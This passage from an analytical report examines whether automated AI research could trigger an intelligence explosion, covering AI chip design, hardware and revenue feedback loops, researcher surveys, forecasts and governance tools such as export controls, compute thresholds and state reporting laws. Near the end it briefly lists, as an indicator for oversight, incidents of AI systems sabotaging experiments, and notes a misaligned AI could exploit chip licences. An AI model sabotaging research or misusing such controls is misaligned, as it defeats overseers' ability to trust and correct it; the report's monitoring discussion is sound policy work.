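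Language-model agents can now help with most of these steps. *NL2GDS* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes circuit code, runs the open-source design program OpenLane, reads its logs and fixes errors. OpenLane has about 800 settings and each run produces thousands of files, so much of the work is reading output and adjusting settings. Cadence, which sells chip design software, also announced an agent for design and verification in February 2026, according to *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026).

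An agent system called Design Conductor 2.0 used a research paper to design an accelerator, a specialised chip for running language models. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls this the most direct example of AI designing AI hardware, and *CHIA* (2026) reports that it took 80 hours. That time covers the design but not manufacturing, and it doesn't show that the accelerator would outperform Nvidia's. AlphaEvolve made a smaller change, simplifying an arithmetic circuit in the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip that Google uses widely. Other agents rewrite the program that turns circuit code into gates, which could improve every design the program processes.

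How agents work also affects the result. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) let agents describe a circuit in a more abstract language first and refine the detailed code afterwards. On 11 tasks, these circuits ran 2.6 times as fast on average as those that agents wrote directly in detailed code. Agents designed both sets of circuits, so the result doesn't show how either method compares with human engineers.

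Simulation lets agents check a circuit's logic fairly easily. But manufacturing defects and some electrical faults appear only in physical chips, and correcting one can take months because the factory has to make the chip again.

### The AlphaChip dispute

Google has used AI for chip layout the longest. It introduced its AlphaChip system in 2020 and described it in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to position a chip's large blocks. Anna Goldie, one of its creators, claims that it produces "superhuman" layouts in hours, while people need weeks or months. Google says the system saved thousands of hours of human effort on each new TPU generation, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. The company also said AlphaChip had helped lay out three generations of TPUs, according to The Decoder's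 *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

Critics doubt that AlphaChip's layouts are better than those of other automatic tools. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* argues that the *Nature* paper withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce the results. According to *Communications of the ACM*, two of the critics, Patrick Madden and Igor Markov, produced data in which AlphaChip did worse than many other tools. The magazine asked Google for benchmark results and didn't get them.

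Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that a critical 2023 paper didn't run the method as published. In particular, it skipped the pretraining on other chips that lets AlphaChip learn from experience. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) has since tested both a fine-tuned version and one trained from scratch, and released public benchmarks based on modern manufacturing technology.

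Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit to manufacture, but not that they are better than the alternatives. The dispute matters more for AlphaChip's reputation than for the speed of a feedback loop, because even if layout took no time, the chip would still need verification, manufacture and testing.

### From a design to a running data centre

Google's first TPU went from the start of design to use in data centres in 15 months, which was unusually fast. More complex AI chips typically take two to three years to reach volume production. AI can shorten design and verification, and help engineers find faults in the first samples. It can do much less to shorten the months each silicon wafer spends in the factory, where machines build up the circuits layer by layer.

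Chip improvements that existing factories can make avoid the longest wait, which is for a new factory to be built. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024, though the company builds faster in Taiwan. A new manufacturing process also takes longer to introduce than a new design, because the factory must install and adjust new machines.

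A better processor doesn't help much if the factory can't get the fast memory that AI chips also need. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (April 2026) reported a shortage that had raised memory prices sharply, along with shortages of fibre-optic cable, electric power and land. Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, has also limited the supply of AI chips since 2023.

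The finished chips need electricity. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centres can avoid some of this delay by generating their own power. In 2024, xAI said it had built a 100,000-chip data centre in Memphis in 122 days, and it used gas turbines on the site. Companies can therefore partly overcome the power constraint by spending more, although turbines can also be in short supply.

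### How long an improvement takes to come back

A better chip design affects AI progress only once enough of the new chips have been made. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, chips made in the last seven months provide half of all capacity. If a new design is 50 per cent faster and every factory switches to it at once, total capacity after seven months is 25 per cent higher than with the old design.

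The table follows such an improvement from discovery to a newly trained model. The training time comes from Davidson and colleagues, and the time for volume production is the seven months above. The other times are rough assumptions, and the table leaves out delays for new factories and grid connections.

| Step | Chip, current design methods | Chip, AI does the design | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
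| Design and verification, or small experiments | 15 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| First samples, testing and corrections | 7 months | 7 months | none |
| Volume production | 7 months | 7 months | none |
| Installation | 2 months | 2 months | none |
| Training a new model | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 34 months | 20 months | 4 months |

Making chip design 15 times as fast makes the whole chip cycle only 1.7 times as fast. Software could go through eight cycles of improvement in the time chips take to go through one, or five if AI did the chip design. A developer could shorten the wait by reserving the first new chips for its next training run, but would wait years longer if it needed a new factory.

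Hardware can still improve steadily despite these delays because chip companies work on several generations at once. A new generation can arrive every year even if each takes three years to develop. But the chips that arrive this year were designed with tools from two or three years ago, so the delay limits how quickly better AI can accelerate hardware progress.

### Diminishing returns in chip research

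Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied the research behind Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors had fallen by about 7 per cent a year.

Chip progress between 1971 and 2014 implies a high r, the returns to research, which would favor a chip loop. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while the research workforce grew about 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore supported about five doublings of the number of transistors. Davidson and colleagues also put the historical return at about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of hardware research.

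The figure of five is too high for a loop in which AI supplies only the thinking, because chip research also uses expensive machines and test wafers. Davidson and colleagues expect the return to be lower when only intellectual work grows. Ho and Whitfill divided their software figures by three to allow for a fixed supply of compute, which brought the estimates below 1. Dividing the chip figure by three leaves about 1.7, which is still above 1, but nobody has shown that labour has the same weight in both kinds of research.

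Chips have less room to improve than software. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current technology, and about a million-fold if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. They estimate a trillion-fold improvement for software, with large uncertainty. If chip performance kept doubling every two years, it would improve 100-fold in about 13 years and a million-fold in 40. An accelerating loop would reach these limits sooner, though returns would probably fall well before then. The million-fold improvement also requires technologies that nobody manufactures today, so the 100-fold estimate is a better guide to the coming decade.

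### Does revenue already pay for the compute?

Companies can also get more compute by spending more, and Anthropic's accounts give the clearest evidence that AI revenue can pay for it. In the first nine months of 2026, the company had revenue of $33.24 billion, and its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). These figures imply that it spent about $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 57 per cent of revenue, compared with about 1.7 times revenue a year earlier.

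*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. Revenue therefore covered about 97 per cent of operating costs. Anthropic has so far needed little of its investors' money for running costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had raised $141 billion by the time of its October filing and still held $131 billion.

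OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). Its operating loss that quarter was $13.5 billion, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026). Investors therefore financed about 57 per cent of its operating costs, compared with about a third for the two companies together.

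OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 but still expects to burn $40 billion in cash, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If both forecasts hold, outside money will cover a little over a quarter of its spending that year, down from more than half in 2026.

AI developers rent much of their compute, so their operating costs leave out most of the money that builds data centres. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes deals in which a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. One deal raised $35 billion and another $63 billion. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also supply its compute, so some of their investment comes back to them as rent.

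Large technology companies pay for most of the construction. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $496.7 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, 93 per cent more than a year earlier. Their operations generated $498 billion in cash, up only 24 per cent, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Much of that cash came from advertising, shopping and ordinary software, so profits from older businesses are funding a large part of the AI build-out.

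The four companies can't keep raising spending four times as fast as income without borrowing. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Together, the four could invest as much as $740 billion in the whole of 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that large data-centre companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would still be rapid growth but slower than in 2026.

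The revenue loop therefore already works for a leading developer, but not yet for the industry. Customers now pay for nearly all of Anthropic's operations and less than half of OpenAI's, while investors, lenders and older businesses finance most of the hardware. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, or 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly to future compute. Some of the agreements last up to 20 years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a company could go bankrupt if it buys compute for growth that arrives a year late.

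Shortages also weaken the loop because higher prices absorb part of each extra dollar. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts. Meta raised its 2026 budget partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). Competition can weaken the loop too. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Nobody has yet separated the effect of better models on revenue from that of new customers, marketing or lower prices.

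### Is hardware too slow to matter?

The case for ignoring hardware depends on its delays. Davidson and colleagues argue that even if AI automated chip research and software research at the same time, software could drive the vast majority of progress because its gains arrive sooner. On the timetable above, a year-long software explosion would end before the first AI-designed chips reached a data centre.

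A longer cycle matters less if each cycle achieves more. The next table applies the simplest case of Burtsev's model to the cycle times above. In this case, an extra improvement grows by at most a factor of r in each cycle. The table uses an r of 1.2 for software, the low end of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and 5 for chips. The last column divides both values of r by three.

| Loop | Cycle | Maximum yearly growth of an extra improvement | With returns divided by three |
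|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 months | 1.7 times | Fades |
| Chips, current design methods | 34 months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Chips, AI does the design | 20 months | 2.6 times | 1.4 times |

High returns can therefore make up for a cycle eight times as long. But the comparison is sensitive to the value of r for software, since an r of 1.9 would raise software's figure in the third column to about 7. If software returns are that high, hardware matters little at first. If software returns are near or below 1, chips could become the stronger loop, though an acceleration would take years to become obvious.

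Davidson and colleagues reach a similar ranking by judgment. They give the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of being strong enough to accelerate on its own, the chip technology loop 65 per cent and the chip production loop 80 per cent. These figures exclude human obstacles such as regulation and do not cover how soon the acceleration would begin. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware loops start slowly but eventually become very fast. If many algorithms work best in large training runs, new chips could also restart the stalled software loop.

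Chip production has the simplest argument for strong returns. If robots can build everything needed to make chips, including more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles output, and improving the robots raises it further. Davidson and colleagues estimate that production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. Scarce raw materials could reduce the returns, although they note that innovation has historically more than offset such scarcity.

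That argument depends on general-purpose robots that don't yet exist, and recent growth in capacity is not evidence for it. People build and run today's factories, and AI chip production could grow quickly partly because it began as a small share of advanced chip production. Once AI chips take up most of that production, further growth will depend much more on new factories. At 3.3-fold growth a year, capacity would rise about 65-fold in the three and a half years that TSMC's first Arizona factory took to reach volume production. Better chips could supply part of that increase, but for the rest, the industry would have to start building factories years before it knew whether the demand would come.

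## What researchers and forecasters expect

People who build AI systems know which experiments failed and what delays their teams' work, and little of this is published. Their opinions are therefore useful evidence about which channels would drive AI improvement and which would stall. But few of them have a track record as forecasters, and many work for companies with a stake in the answer.

### Company staff and academics

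*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at other technology companies or non-profit organisations.

Most of the company staff saw a fairly clear path from today's methods to automated AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. But one professor thought automated search over training settings could keep improving models, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

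Participants raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and many of them expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. The interviewers didn't ask anyone to rank the limits, so the counts don't measure how much each one matters.

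Participants also disagreed about whether companies would sell their best research systems. Ten mentioned that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research, and one former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Ten mentioned that companies need revenue and investors, which favors selling. The software loop and the revenue loop would compete for the same chips.

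Twenty of the 25 respondents named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 must have done both, so people who worry about automated AI research aren't necessarily confident that it will lead to explosive growth.

These numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who found the topic silly had little reason to accept. They found seven participants through papers on the subject, eight through related workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They did make a point of including dissenters. The counts are also rough, since the number of participants who rejected the possibility of recursive improvement is one in one passage and two in another.

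The gap between companies and universities has several possible causes. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail. Participants also said that strong believers tend to join the companies, and sceptical participants added that investors reward big promises. Academics have incentives too, since reviewers reward criticism and talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. A much larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy, though its questions covered AI progress more broadly.

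### Five researchers on compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine full automation. The scenario had the same 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden later simulated, but the company also had enough extra chips to run the copies, and its other compute kept growing at the usual rate.

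Most of the five said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. The five guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with great uncertainty. If that gain is spread evenly over the 900-fold increase in labour, each doubling would speed up progress by only 7 to 36 per cent.

The researchers expected a shortage of compute to limit some work more than others. Writing the code is most of the cost of a small experiment, so AI labour could make many more of them possible. Large runs would gain less, because researchers remove most of the bugs at small scale first. Fine-tuning uses little compute, and one researcher thought a shortage of talent held it back more than a shortage of chips. Another suggested having AI workers solve problems and training the next model on their combined output. A third expected a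 company short of compute to have some of its agents earn money to buy more. On these views, AI labour would shift from large pretraining experiments to post-training, producing data and earning revenue.

The researchers disagreed about how much better AI could get at choosing experiments. One thought noisy results limit how good it can get at this. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing them better would be very valuable.

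The interviews date from March 2024, before reasoning models and most coding agents. Forethought found the participants through its authors' contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Their emphasis on compute is stronger evidence for that reason, since they had no obvious bias towards predicting slow progress.

### Forecasts that ask different questions

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have done exceptionally well at predicting world events. The main question was whether effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

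The experts gave this threefold acceleration a median probability of 20 per cent, and the superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. Both groups thought post-training was the part most likely to speed up and that physical compute was unlikely to speed up. If software and compute had each supplied half of earlier progress, and compute continued at the same pace, software would have to improve five times as fast as before for overall progress to be three times as fast.

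The deadline also makes the event harder to achieve, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If progress kept its old pace for the first 18 months, it would have to run at nine times that pace for the last six. The low probabilities may therefore reflect the short deadline as much as doubts about the loop.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5 per cent. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. So part of the disagreement is about the effects of automation rather than its timing. The medians are not robust, because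 there were so few participants and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a much higher probability for a different event, AI research without human involvement, by which he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) puts the chance at 60 per cent or more by the end of 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he gives 30 per cent by 2027 and relies mainly on benchmark trends.

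A forecaster could consistently accept both numbers, because Clark's forecast is about what a system can do and sets no minimum for how fast progress would then be. Such a system could also appear in December 2028, too late to affect the outcome of METR's question.

Anthropic, Clark's employer, published its warning about self-improvement and urged an industry-wide pause while it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). A claim that AI will soon build itself can attract investors, though a pause would cost the company money. Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

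Ryan Greenblatt puts roughly even odds, with no date attached, on a software-only acceleration being feasible, meaning that it could raise effective compute more than 500-fold above its trend. He based this partly on a rough calculation with guessed inputs, such as researchers working 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute. A reader found an error in the calculation. With the same inputs, the corrected version gives the feedback loop a strength of about 0.9, just too weak to accelerate. Greenblatt accepted the correction, but he had also come to think that doubling algorithmic efficiency probably quadruples the output of AI labour instead of doubling it. That change alone would raise the strength to about 1.8.

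The interviews also use a different definition. Field and colleagues told participants that an intelligence explosion means exponential growth that eventually needs no people, but set no minimum speed. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both require very fast progress, so a researcher could expect an explosion by the interviewers' definition but not by the other two.

### The record of the forecasters

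The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about AI research. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

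This is a reason to be suspicious of low forecasts, but the evidence is narrower than it looks. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant five solved, and that earlier models had together already solved three. Both sides expect fast progress on programming tests anyway, because programs can check the answers.

The panel's highlights include a hardware forecast but no probability for an acceleration. The median expert expected the power capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17 per cent a year. That figure covers more than AI and excludes improvements in chips. Still, it doesn't suggest that the panel expected chip production to rise sharply this decade.

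A question's wording can mislead readers even when the forecasters understand it. An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". A critic noticed that the published summary presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster certain that 30 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 30, however likely she thought rapid progress was.

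Forecasts built on explicit models can be just as unstable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that, over eight months, changes to its model moved the median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years. Most of the shift came from modeling automated AI research differently, and less came from new evidence.

### The judgement of the 22 authors

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is the broadest statement from people who take the possibility seriously. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years.

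They name four frictions that could prevent an explosion, and treat compute and data separately within one of them:

| Friction | Their judgement | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Would not prevent an explosion | Estimates of r, from limited data |
| Compute | Mixed evidence | Company spending data, and predictions from small training runs |
| Data | Varies by field | Fast checks in mathematics and programming, slow ones in biology |
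| Tasks that are hard to automate | Need not prevent one if automation advances fast enough | A theoretical model |
| Processes that take a long time | Unknown | No direct evidence |

The judgement about diminishing returns is the most confident, but it depends on the judgement about compute, because the estimates of r come from years when the supply of chips was growing. If compute becomes a bottleneck, the case against diminishing returns weakens. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested such growth models only on technologies that improved by a few per cent a year.

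To show how much labour matters, the paper argues that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. Even if that is right, extra researchers might not help much. In the equally weighted formula for labour and compute, with a ρ of −0.5, a tenth of the labour cuts the pace to 23 per cent of today's, but ten times the labour raises it only 2.3-fold.

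The paper cautiously concludes that a coherent route to an explosion fits the existing evidence, but that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold. It gives no probability. The paper has many authors, but it is not independent support for the other forecasts, because those authors include Clark, as well as Davidson and Eth, whose own research appears among the evidence.

### The sceptics' position

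Someone can expect AI to do most of the work in AI research and still be sceptical of recursive improvement. Many sceptics expect something else to limit the rate of progress once AI does that work.

Compute is one possible bottleneck, and even Davidson, in his Forethought note, calls this the best objection to a software explosion. If the objection is right, progress would again follow the supply of chips, and hardware and revenue would be the leading channels. Cunningham and colleagues add that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth of compute. Software and hardware progress would then slow together.

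Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the 2024 estimates of returns to research, recall on the podcast Epoch After Hours that people used to think of AI progress mainly as a search for better algorithms. That gave them no reliable way to predict it, so they asked researchers when computers would match human vision, and the researchers had no good method for answering. The same problem applies to most of the probabilities above, because nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI company. Trends in compute are easier to measure, but they predict future capability only if the relationship between compute and capability stays the same, and automated research could change it.

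The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the need for real-world experience limits AI development. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarises to him his argument that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to encounter real failures before it can learn from them. Developers must wait for that data, and the public may refuse to be test subjects in the meantime. A larger automated workforce could analyse the failures faster, but it couldn't make them happen sooner or persuade people to accept them.

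This argument is strongest for broad capability. A company can test research agents internally, so Narayanan's limit could hold for driving or medicine while the software loop kept accelerating. To stop the loop as well, the limit would have to apply to research judgement, where the argument has some force. If a three-month training run is the only real test of a decision, a company can run only four such tests in sequence each year, however many agents it uses. It can run several in parallel if it has the chips, so the number of tests also depends on compute.

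A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that he expected recursive improvement to be a gradual process that others could watch. He said people wrongly imagine it as something absent today that someone will one day switch on. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is consistent with his description. The estimate is evidence against the view that AI assistance makes no difference to the pace, but not against the view that compute will limit progress later, because Anthropic was still adding chips.

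## How governance options change with the channel that drives acceleration

Governments can control chips much more easily than ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large AI data centres are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few firms make them. In 2020, TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC relies on. New factories take years to build, so governments would notice the orders and building sites before a hardware-driven acceleration arrived. They would also notice an acceleration driven by revenue, because companies would have to spend the money on chips.

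Researchers or agents can find software improvements on chips their company already owns, so a government that watched only chip orders could miss a software-driven acceleration. Anyone who learns of an improvement can also copy it. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

### Export controls and data centres

Export controls work best against hardware-driven acceleration. A country that can't buy advanced chips, or the machines that make them, has to develop its own, and ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But export controls don't slow software-driven acceleration in the country that imposes them, and rivals keep the chips they already have.

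Export controls limit what a rival gains by copying software. A rival with the same algorithms but a tenth as many chips can run only a tenth as many AI researchers. But if efficiency triples every year and the rival keeps up with the new algorithms, in about two years it can run as many as the leader runs today. When software and hardware improve together, export controls therefore only delay a rival, and the delay is shorter the faster software improves.

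Officials now aim chip export controls at whole countries and companies because they can't see what an exported chip is used for. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would need a renewable digital licence and would slow down or stop when it expired. Such licences would let governments target particular uses, but attackers or a misaligned AI system could exploit them to shut computers down.

Governments could also inspect data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, so inspectors could find most large sites, though some might be underground or inside other industrial buildings. If hardware were driving the acceleration, inspectors could track it by counting chips. A software loop may not change the number of chips, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre that moves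 half its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers looks much the same from outside. The operator would have to report its workloads, which could expose private data and trade secrets.

### Thresholds that lose their meaning

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. California, New York and Illinois all set this threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It works well while larger training runs drive progress, because the most capable models cross it.

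Better algorithms weaken compute thresholds. If a threshold covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer can match a model trained at the threshold two years later with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The new model is just as capable, but the threshold doesn't cover it.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^26 model | Time until 10^26 is enough to match a 10^27 model |
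|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 100 times | 1.0 × 10^22 | 6 months |

The first row is close to the rate the training experiments imply for pretraining on a fixed amount of compute. The last row is roughly what the threefold rate would be if it sped up by a factor of four.

A fixed compute threshold would still cover the leading developers. Sastry and colleagues point out that greater efficiency reduces the compute needed for a given capability, but the most capable models will keep using the most compute as long as larger runs bring worthwhile gains. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* includes a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The models that fall below the threshold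 will mostly come from developers behind the leaders.

The compute threshold would not give warning of a software loop at the leading companies. A company could train a series of models with the same compute, each far more capable than the last, and the law would treat them all alike. Illinois counts both the original training run and later training that materially modifies the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That would include much of post-training, but not a better scaffold, which uses no training compute.

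Lawmakers could keep covering the same level of capability by cutting the threshold ninefold every two years, but each cut would bring in more small developers. California's SB 53 leaves room for changes by requiring a state review of relevant developments every year from 2027. The act also includes a finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that developers who are smaller or behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks that require new law.

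### Would a limit on compute slow a software loop?

Software progress may depend on chips more than these examples suggest. If experiments are the bottleneck, or the best algorithms help only in large training runs, limiting chips also slows software progress.

Even if experiments needed no compute, a company with fewer chips could run fewer AI researchers. In the Jones model with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, halving a company's chips makes each doubling of efficiency take 1.5 times as long. Ten doublings would take 34 months instead of 22, though the loop would still accelerate. The delay is longer if experiments also need compute. In the equally weighted formula for labour and compute, halving both inputs halves the pace, however easily one can replace the other.

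These calculations assume that a government takes half the chips out of use. Blocking new purchases would have much less effect, since a software loop can run on the chips a company already has. To slow that loop, a government would have to limit how much installed compute goes to research, so it would again need to know what the chips are running. Compute limits also have the most effect when experiments are a tight bottleneck, which is when a software explosion is least likely anyway.

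### What current laws require about internal use

Companies use new models in their own research before selling access to them, so a software loop could be well under way before the public sees its results. SB 53 partly addresses this. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers submit these summaries confidentially, and the Legislature's digest of the act says they are exempt from public-records requests.

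Illinois's SB 315 also requires summaries every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but these reports come only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits will be annual and start in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether a developer complies with the act and assess its internal compliance controls. Neither task requires them to measure whether research is accelerating. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

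Employees might notice an acceleration before auditors do. Illinois requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally, while New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

None of these duties measures acceleration. A version of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly defines catastrophic risk by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A company whose research had become ten times as fast would have to report the speedup as a catastrophic risk only if it thought such an incident had become a material risk.

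The schedules are also slow. At ten times today's pace, the three months between summaries would contain two and a half years of progress at today's rate, and the year between audits would contain ten years of it.

The EU AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. But training compute reveals little about a loop driven by better algorithms. In the paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the EU, either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report.

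### Indicators that could separate the channels

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators and suggests that governments set up confidential reporting for four of them:

- how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run
- incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments
- how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, internal use and customers
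- the share of research spending that goes on compute

A single indicator can mislead. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff, so that compute makes up 80 per cent of the total. If the company replaces half its staff with $1 billion worth of AI agents, the share rises to 90 per cent. But the share also reaches 90 per cent if the company keeps all its staff and spends another $10 billion on larger training runs. The first change suggests automation, while the second suggests ordinary growth in hardware. How the company divides its compute would distinguish the two cases, because only the first increases internal use of AI.

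Most of these indicators lag behind events. A company could automate almost all of its research and still be slowed by one human task, such as setting the direction. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the indicators.

Companies would also collect most of the figures themselves, and might understate automation to avoid regulation. Independent auditors could check the figures, as METR did at Anthropic, but companies may object to publishing the results because they could help competitors. Confidential reports to a government would reduce this problem, although Sastry and colleagues warn that each new recipient creates another opportunity for a leak.

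### Limits on the pace of automated research

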